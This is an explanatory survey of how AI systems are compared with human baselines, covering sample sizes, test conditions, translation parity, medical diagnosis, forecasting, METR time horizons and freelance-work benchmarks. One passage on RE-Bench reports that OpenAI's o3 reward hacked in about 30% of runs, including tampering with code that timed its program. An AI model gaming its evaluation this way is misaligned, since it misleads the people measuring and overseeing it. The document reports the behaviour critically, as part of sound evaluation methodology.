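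Scores from the public and semi-private games are easily mixed up, as in The Decoder's report on OpenAI's new settings. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But the first score comes from the public games, and the second is apparently from the semi-private ones, since The Decoder describes it as four times the previous record, which was 7.8% on that set. On the public games, Han and colleagues put Opus 5 at 40.68% with the official harness, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

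*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The official leaderboard leaves out public games, so the company models' scores below should all come from semi-private games.

| System | Games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Semi-private | 81.2% | Not given |
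| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner | Fully private | 72.56%, with its own harness | Does not apply |

Competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware, and their developers may design them for these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard by running an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours. The entry recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files as it played, so part of its success is due to the people who designed that procedure.

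GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from little experience. The model had not seen the games, nobody had built its harness for them, and its memory was roughly as continuous as a person's. However, it had unlimited time to think, and ARC Prize points out that its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn outside tests.

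## Which people should stand for human performance?

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench both compare AI systems with what they call human performance, but ARC-AGI-3 tests members of the public and DiG-bench tests invited puzzle enthusiasts. Building a human baseline requires deciding whom to test, how many people to include, how to recruit, train and pay them, what tools to allow, which questions to ask and how to reduce the results to one figure. Each of these choices can move the baseline enough to change whether humans or AI systems come out ahead.

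Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models and concluded that most of the comparisons weren't very trustworthy. Many of the studies tested too few people, and others gave people and AI systems tasks that looked alike but differed in substance. The reviewers argue that baselines should be more rigorous and more openly documented. They drew on how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people to recommend how to design, run and report a baseline. They condensed these recommendations into a checklist, which they used for the review and which other researchers can use to plan a study.

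A checklist is good at catching omissions. It can't tell researchers which people to test, because that depends on what they want to claim.

### Population and recruitment

For claims about people in general, Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. They require this schooling because many abilities that matter in real situations develop fully only in adulthood and with education. This makes their baseline somewhat harder to match than the average adult's performance.

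The same sample would be useless for a claim about expert work. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. It recruited specialists who had not helped build the benchmark, about three-quarters of them with doctorates. Each one was given questions from their own field, so a physicist's guesses about cell biology did not count as expert performance.

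Researchers who use whichever people are easiest to find can end up with a very weak baseline. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) examines a 2023 study that compared ChatGPT 3.5 with doctors who had answered 195 medical questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. Collins downloaded the answers and found that the doctors' averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. One doctor replied to a question about arm pain when sneezing with only "The answer simply is no".

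Collins does not think this makes the comparison worthless. He points out that people who debate whether AI should replace doctors tend to imagine an ideal doctor, when real doctors are often curt. But a doctor typing a quick reply on a forum has no duty to the person asking, so the study supports a claim about forum answers much better than a claim about medical care.

### How many people?

Suppose ten experts take a test and average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of their average is 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. For a group of ten, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side (the multiplier comes from the *t*-distribution and is larger for smaller groups), which gives 40 ± 10.7, or about 29% to 51%. A model that scores 50% is ten points ahead of these experts but has not clearly outperformed the average expert, because its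 score is within that interval.

The interval depends heavily on the number of people:

| Experts tested | 95% interval for their average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% to 77% |
| 5 | 21% to 59% |
| 10 | 29% to 51% |
| 20 | 33% to 47% |
| 40 | 35% to 45% |

The number of experts needed depends on the size of the gap between the human and model scores. Three would be too few for almost any comparison, but ten would be plenty if the model had scored 90%.

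This interval is an estimate of the experts' average score, not of the range of individual scores. If the experts' scores follow a normal curve, about one expert in four still beats a model that scores 50%. The model's score is also uncertain, because a different set of questions would have given a different result. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Some of this uncertainty cancels out in the comparison if people and the model answer the same questions, since a hard question usually lowers both scores.

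Some researchers keep recruiting people until their results stop changing much. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent under questioning, interviewed 63 people in five waves. After each wave, it compared everyone interviewed so far with everyone interviewed by the end of the previous wave, and it stopped recruiting because none of the differences was statistically significant. This is a poor stopping rule because the two groups overlap. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both groups, so a significant difference was very unlikely however the 10 new people answered. It would have been better to decide in advance how narrow the confidence interval had to be.

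Recruiting more people the same way also doesn't correct a lopsided sample. *PICon* used snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, and Koreans were overrepresented as a result. Interviewing 600 people this way would have given a more precise figure for the same unrepresentative group.

### Training, pay and permitted tools

*TasteVal* paid its experts to read up on their field and told them beforehand only roughly what problem they would face, so they could refresh their knowledge but not prepare a solution. This is a sensible way to train experts for a test of judgement. If a test uses unfamiliar software or controls, people also need practice with those, or the baseline will partly measure how quickly they learn to use them.

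Pay affects effort. A fixed fee for each finished task, such as the $200 that *ABC-Bench* (2026) paid biologists, gives people a reason to finish but none to check their work. A bonus for accuracy would give them a reason to check, but it would also increase the temptation to use forbidden help.

The help available to human participants now usually means AI. *ABC-Bench* barred it and checked compliance with screenshots. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build and improve other AI agents, let people use the coding assistant Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The AI results came from the same model, so the comparison measures how much a person adds to Opus 4.8. An employer would want to know this when deciding whether to keep a programmer. A ban is better for finding out whether the model can do something that previously required an expert.

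### Test items and viewing conditions

Even with the right people, a small change in how they see the questions can reverse the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first checked 101 papers that had introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about a picture. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of people. One paper stated a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang's team notes that some of these baselines may have come from careful studies, but readers can't tell which.

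The team then ran its own experiment with 153 people and 960 questions from ten of the benchmarks. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. People saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the picture.

| Condition | Picture shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
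|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the picture | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | As long as they liked | After the picture | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as they liked | Before the picture | 81.0% |

Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen outscored the people who had only a glimpse, but only six outscored the people in guided search. Whether seven of the models count as better than people therefore depends on the condition people were tested under, which almost none of the 101 papers reports. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and outscored people in every condition.

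Human scores also depend on the number of answer options. On 192 questions that had been cut to two options, restoring the original options (up to five) lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Much of this drop occurs because guesses are less likely to be right. In guided search, people scored 73.6% on the two-option versions, which is what they would score if they knew the answer 47% of the time and guessed otherwise. With a one-in-four chance of guessing right, they would score about 60%, close to the 57.8% they actually scored. A human score from a two-option test therefore shouldn't be compared directly with a model's score from a four-option test.

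Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard baseline, because models also receive the question together with the picture and have no time limit. They warn against treating it as the best that people can do. V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, has questions about small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but people in guided search got 60.6%. The display probably explains much of the difference, since the pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in. For such questions, the team advises letting people zoom or labelling the score as limited by the screen.

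### The average, the best person or the team

The last choice is how to summarise the results. The mean is usual, but when only a few people are tested, one person who gives up can distort it, much as one huge score distorts an average over Atari games. Using the median avoids this problem.

*TasteVal* instead uses the best human attempt at each task. It recruited 24 experts, and at least two of them tried each task. This baseline rises with the number of attempts. If experts' scores average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the better of two experts will score about 48% on average, and the best of ten about 63%. The increase reflects both skill and luck on the day. If one task has two attempts and another has five, the AI system faces a higher standard on the second, even when the tasks are equally hard.

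In *AppSci-Bench*, where two people tried each task, the AI agent did worse than the better person on most tasks but beat at least one of them on all but three. One could accurately report either that people usually won or that neither side was consistently ahead.

### Machine translation "parity"

The best-documented case in which the choice of human baseline changed the conclusion comes from machine translation. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators, meaning that raters' scores for the two showed no statistically significant difference. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time.

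Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, took the same human and machine translations and asked professional translators which conveyed the Chinese more accurately. Shown single sentences, the professionals preferred the machine translation 103 times and the human one 86 times, which is not a significant difference. Shown whole articles, they preferred the human translation 104 times and the machine one 74 times, a significant difference.

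In one article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation gave it three different names in six sentences, including "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable in a sentence on its own, and a rater who sees only that sentence can't notice the inconsistency.

The raters' expertise mattered too. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine translations. In the combined analysis in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), the professionals rated the human translation significantly higher than the machine's, while the non-experts, who were language-technology researchers,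 did not. This part of the evidence is thin because it rests on two professionals and three researchers.

The 2020 paper also tested a second professional translation, by a different translator, which the agency had edited heavily to make the English read well, removing some of the content. Professional raters who read whole articles preferred this version for accuracy 50% of the time and the machine's 41% of the time, a difference that was not significant. They preferred the first human translation to the second by 64% to 27%. On accuracy, then, the machine did worse than one professional translation and roughly as well as another.

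The test material was also a problem, because half of the "Chinese" sentences had originally been written in English and were translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The human translation was significantly better than the machine's on sentences first written in Chinese, but not on the others. Läubli and colleagues therefore recommend using original texts, whole documents, professional raters, separate ratings for fluency and accuracy, and human translations that have not been heavily edited for style.

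Machines have improved a great deal since then. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the rankings of human and machine translations at WMT, a yearly translation contest. The human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of three in 2024, when it ranked between second and ninth. This is good evidence that machines now beat the human translations in these test sets, but weaker evidence that they beat the best translators, because across the three years annotators found errors in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

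### Doctors without their usual resources

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) reported that a Microsoft AI system diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as experienced doctors. The Microsoft team built a test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right on average. The best doctor got 41%. Microsoft's system, which ran OpenAI's model o3 as a panel of five simulated doctors with different roles, got about 80%, and its most accurate version got 85.5%.

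The doctors had to work without search engines, medical websites or AI. The researchers had good reason to forbid these, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up, consult colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist. All 21 doctors were generalists, and the cases covered every branch of medicine. The researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

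Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their doctors' results a first approximation. They didn't retest the doctors with their usual resources, so nobody knows how much the gap would shrink. Sixty points is a large gap to close, and even the best doctor was far behind. Still, "four times as accurate" is a comparison with doctors under exam conditions. The researchers could have allowed textbooks, guidelines and a search tool that blocked the journal and any discussion of its cases.

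They also ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. An individual doctor with access to a search engine is a reasonable comparison for a patient in a remote clinic with one generalist, but the wrong one for a claim that AI could replace referral and consultation. The existing data would allow a first look at teamwork, because the doctors produced 764 diagnoses, or about 14 for each case. Counting how often the most common answer was right would show whether a group of generalists does better than one, but not what specialists add.

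### Ten forecasters against ten bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids many of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and many AI bots estimate the probabilities of future events, such as Tesla delivering a certain number of cars in a quarter. The events haven't happened yet, so neither side can look up or memorise the answers.

In the spring 2026 round, according to Metaculus's report, the professionals and the bots both answered 99 of the questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts in the same way, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored the two teams against each other. A score of zero means they did equally well.

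| Round | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935). These figures imply a 95% interval of roughly six points in either direction, so the bots could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the professionals. The improvement since 2025 is much too large for chance to be a good explanation.

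The individual results look better for people. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. These rankings use each forecaster's total score, so they penalise a bot for every question it doesn't answer. One bot in the spring answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, although its average score was higher than those of six of the ten professionals.

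Comparing teams with teams also matters because pooling forecasts tends to improve them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that its headline comparison was between a single model and the median of a crowd of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The objection is fair if the claim is that a model is worse than an individual superforecaster. Metaculus' spring results give a rough idea of how large the effect of pooling is. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. But adding weak members makes a team worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

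### Cheaper baselines

A useful check can cost little, though researchers often object that they can't afford careful baselines because experts are expensive and a benchmark can have thousands of questions. Läubli and colleagues hired nine translators in 2018 and paid them $188.75 each on average. For about $1,700 in fees, the study cast serious doubt on a claim of human parity.

Researchers can save money by testing people on a random sample of the questions. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of about 6,000 listening tasks, gave 24 adults 640 of the tasks, 20 for each of 32 abilities, and compared the models with people on those 640. This cuts the human work by almost 90%. The overall comparison remains fairly precise, since a score near 50% on 640 questions has a standard error of about 2 points. For a single ability with 20 questions, the standard error is about 11 points, which is too large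 to rank scores unless they are far apart.

Another way to get a human baseline is to reuse old data. *CogArena* (2026) tests AI agents with psychology experiments, and for 24 of its 31 human comparisons it calculated the baseline from data released by the original researchers. This costs almost nothing, but the old experiment may differ from the new one. In one task, *CogArena* uses pictures that are probably easier to recognise than the photographs in the original study. People would probably score above the old baseline on these pictures, so the comparison would make AI agents look better relative to people than they are. The developers plan to replace all the reused baselines by testing people on their own platform.

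Kang's team plans to release its participants' answers with the exact questions and the software for running the experiment. This makes the answers safer to reuse, because anyone with a new model can then compare it with people who saw the same questions under known conditions.

Having models imitate people would be cheaper still, but this does not seem to work yet. Kang's team asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer after, for example, an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models' accuracy changed by at most 3 points between viewing conditions, whereas people's changed by 14.

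Researchers can also spend the money where it could change the conclusion. In the medical study, testing another 20 doctors under the same rules would have made the 19.9% more precise but no more relevant. Retesting a few of the original doctors with their usual resources would have been more informative. When a model is within a few points of the human average, more participants are worth paying for. Where testing people isn't feasible, developers can follow *STREAM (ChemBio)*'s rule for chemical and biological tests by explaining why and giving another reference point, such as experts' estimates of how people would do.

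## How should time, cost and attempts be matched in long tasks?

Most of the tests described so far take minutes or a few hours. When a task takes a person a day or a week, the evaluator also has to decide how long each side may work, how much it may spend and how many attempts count. AI agents are fast and cheap and can restart any number of times, while people are slow and expensive but tend to keep making progress. Which side wins can therefore depend on whether the evaluator matches time, cost or attempts.

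### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, ran the best-known experiment on this question in 2024. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program for a graphics processor run as fast as possible. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview worked on the same problems. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting code, and 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared.

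| Total time for each problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agent scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most when time was short. The experts gained much more from extra hours than the agents did.

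The human result for 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people. The agents' time was also split into many runs, often of only half an hour, and the best one counted. The comparison therefore matched total hours but not the number of attempts. The agents would have done worse with only one run each.

An eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in computing fees, while METR paid each expert about $1,855 on average, so matching cost would give the agent 15 runs per expert. The experts were only narrowly ahead at eight hours, so the best of those 15 runs would probably have beaten a single expert. An employer choosing between one expert and $1,855 of computing would want this comparison, but someone with a deadline and plenty of money would care more about equal hours.

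The agents in the experiment are long out of date. Later results on the same problems are harder to interpret because newer models sometimes cheated. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (about 30%). In some runs, it tampered with the code that timed its program. On another set of METR tasks, where o3 usually couldn't see how METR would score its work, it cheated in less than 1% of runs. Someone therefore has to inspect the winning run before counting it, especially when it is the best of many.

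### What ten tries are worth

Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at a task, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a benchmark that counts any success will report a success rate of about 89% rather than 20%.

Users benefit from multiple attempts only if they can recognise a good one. The table assumes that a checker looks at up to ten attempts and takes the first that seems right.

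| Checker | Chance of ending up with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 89% |
| Accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones | 69% |
| Accepts every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones | 45% |
| Accepts anything | 20% |

A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests is close to the first row. Someone who asks for a business strategy may be closer to the last row, and the time spent checking ten strategies should also count toward the cost.

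Agents are not always good at checking their own work. In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent-building benchmark, AI systems write their own tests to decide which version of an agent to keep. Across 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 on the benchmark's hidden test. When both scores changed, they moved in the same direction ten times out of eleven, so the model's tests were some guide to progress. But in six of the 24 rounds of improvement, the score on the model's tests rose while the hidden score stayed the same.

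The 89% figure also holds only if attempts are independent, which they usually aren't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9% of the time. With a third of the tasks apparently out of reach, even a perfect checker would raise the success rate to only about two-thirds.

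An evaluator can also score a system by its worst attempt. *AppSci-Bench* has each system build its agent three times and takes the lowest of the three scores on each test question. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would score 99% if any of three independent attempts counts, which is the relevant figure for a scientist looking for one good idea. It would score 51% if all three must succeed, which is the relevant figure for a company that has to send out a correct invoice every time.

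### A ten-hour programming contest

Programming contests have explicit rules on time and attempts, and one also tried to equalise hardware. In July 2025 an OpenAI model competed against leading human programmers in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. According to Ars Technica's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025), contestants had ten hours to work on a single problem, guiding a robot across a grid in as few moves as possible. They all used identical hardware supplied by AtCoder, the organiser. They could submit as often as they liked without penalty, but had to wait five minutes between submissions.

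The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won, scoring about 9.5% higher than the model. The model came second, ahead of the other human finalists.

The five-minute wait limited everyone to about 120 submissions, so the model could not use its speed to get more feedback from the official judge. The hardware rule limited how many candidate programs each side could test privately between submissions. But it almost certainly didn't cover the computing used to run the model itself, since a model of that size runs in a data centre. The rules also could not control for fatigue. Dębiak had slept for about ten hours in the previous three days and described himself as barely alive. He still beat the model, but if he had lost, his exhaustion might have explained the result.

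The result also contrasts with RE-Bench. ALE-Bench, which was built from similar contests, had found that models usually did better in short contests than in long ones, and in this match a person was still ahead after ten hours. Models have improved much since then, so the match is weak evidence of which side would win now.

Other contests penalise failed attempts. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals in September 2025, every rejected submission added 20 minutes to a team's time on that problem if the team later solved it. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, 11 of them on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. The best human team solved 11. The ICPC ranks teams by problems solved and uses time only to break ties, so the system would still have placed first despite its eight rejected submissions.

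### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR has since moved away from giving people and agents the same number of hours. It uses human time to measure how difficult a task is, and then asks how difficult a task an agent can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. METR calculates it like this:

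1. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
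3. It runs each agent six times on every task, within a limit on time and on the amount of text the agent may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards 0%, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time and *H* is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

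*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When *t* = *H*, the formula gives 1/2. Suppose that *H* is eight hours and β is 1. The agent then succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People may fail at eight-hour tasks too, because METR discards failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. If half the professionals also fail at tasks of that length, an agent at its 50% horizon is as reliable as they are.

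Many users need more than 50% reliability, but the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In the formula it equals *H*/4^(1/β), which is two hours in the example but would be 30 minutes if β were 0.5. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its 50% and 80% figures are not independent, because a single slope has to fit both easy and hard tasks. An agent that gets better at very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower its 80% horizon without getting worse at anything.

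*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human time that a task takes. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

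### People who are new to the code

The professionals METR hires have never seen the project before. An employee who has worked on it for years might finish the same task much sooner, because they know where everything is and why it was built that way.

Suppose the hired professionals always take four times as long as insiders. If an insider needs *s* hours, METR records *t* = 4*s*. Putting this into the formula gives

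*p* = 1 / (1 + (4*s*/*H*)^β) = 1 / (1 + (*s*/(*H*/4))^β)

This is the same curve with a horizon of *H*/4. An agent with an eight-hour horizon on METR's scale has a horizon of two hours of insiders' work, so reading the eight hours as insiders' time overstates the horizon fourfold. On a logarithmic chart, the curve moves sideways without changing its slope.

The real factor may be larger than four. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on a few real repairs to METR's own software. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours of a maintainer's work. The sample was small and came entirely from one organisation's code, so these ratios shouldn't be applied to software in general.

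METR acknowledges that its task times are probably longer than people doing equivalent work in their daily jobs would need. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. The horizon is therefore suitable for a claim about replacing a freelancer on an unfamiliar project, but misleading for a claim about replacing the person who built it.

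However, converting to insiders' hours doesn't show that agents would do worse inside a company. The agents were new to the code as well, and might also do better with a year of notes and past conversations. A fair comparison with insiders would give the agents that background too.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If the slowest people give up, the average time of those who finish understates how long the task takes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included and found that they rose by 28% to 47%, a much smaller effect than a factor of five.

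If all human times are wrong by the same factor, the horizon's growth rate doesn't change. For example, if every task is really a quarter as long as METR recorded, every agent's horizon is also a quarter as long, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a percentage error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if familiarity with the code matters more in a week-long project than in a ten-minute repair, or if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. ErnestScribbler could not test the second possibility without more data from METR.

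### Horizons of the newest models

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster after 2024. It has certainly grown faster since. Cotra predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March thought this much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The table below takes its estimates for two Claude models from Cotra, who works at METR, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest result, which is for GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

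| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | Not given here |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | Not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Not given here |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
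| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Not given here |

METR enlarged its set of tasks during this period, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The more serious problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so one more success would raise the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

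Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found in March that replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A few failures on easy tasks are enough to flatten the logistic curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR had assumed. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This finding makes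 some of the earlier growth in time horizons look too impressive, but it is not a reason to dismiss the recent growth.

METR added much longer tasks for its November update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This is understandable, since timing several people on a task that lasts weeks is very expensive. But if the estimators tend to overstate how long such tasks take by a factor of two, horizons in that range will be about twice as long as they should be. METR could check for this bias by timing people on a small random sample of the longest tasks.

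### Would a client accept the work?

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, but much paid work has neither. In later research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

The *Remote Labor Index* avoids matching hours by comparing finished work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, and the median project had cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

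The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the best result rose from six successes to about 99.

This design suits a claim about results, because a client doesn't usually care how long the computing took or how many drafts the agent discarded, as long as the price and delivery date are acceptable. Cost still needs to be reported separately, because a client would not hire an agent that spent $500 on a $200 project.

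Human professionals would also score below 100% on this scale, because each project uses one freelancer's work as the reference and a second competent freelancer would sometimes do worse. If two people are equally good and ties count as successes, either would match or beat the other somewhat more than half the time. The 41.3% is therefore closer to an ordinary professional's result than it looks. Researchers could measure the gap by giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers and having the same evaluators judge their work.

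The *Remote Labor Index* also leaves out projects that need discussion with the client, although many jobs involve such discussion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from inside the research group Epoch AI and judged them by the group's own standard for employees. None of the models met that standard, including the two in the title. One organisation's standard is narrower evidence than 240 projects from many clients, but it is more direct evidence of whether a model could hold a job there.

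METR's November update provides similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged whether the designs were useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none was, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were too few such tasks to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

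*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

Those ratios combine several differences. Naam converted the estimates from models' scores on a general capabilities index, so they aren't direct METR measurements. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would take, familiarity with the code could explain a large part of the gap, given the factor of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found. Real work also includes tasks that nobody can do as described, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall,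 so a small share of impossible tasks can shorten the 80% horizon a lot. The data are good evidence that METR's horizons don't transfer directly to work inside these companies, but weaker evidence that the models are 33 or 41 times less capable than the chart implies.

### People who work with an AI assistant

*AppSci-Bench* compared people assisted by Claude Opus 4.8 with the same model working alone. The two people who tried each task had a soft limit of four hours, while the agent had at most three hours and a limited number of turns. Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored 0.58 and the agent 0.54.

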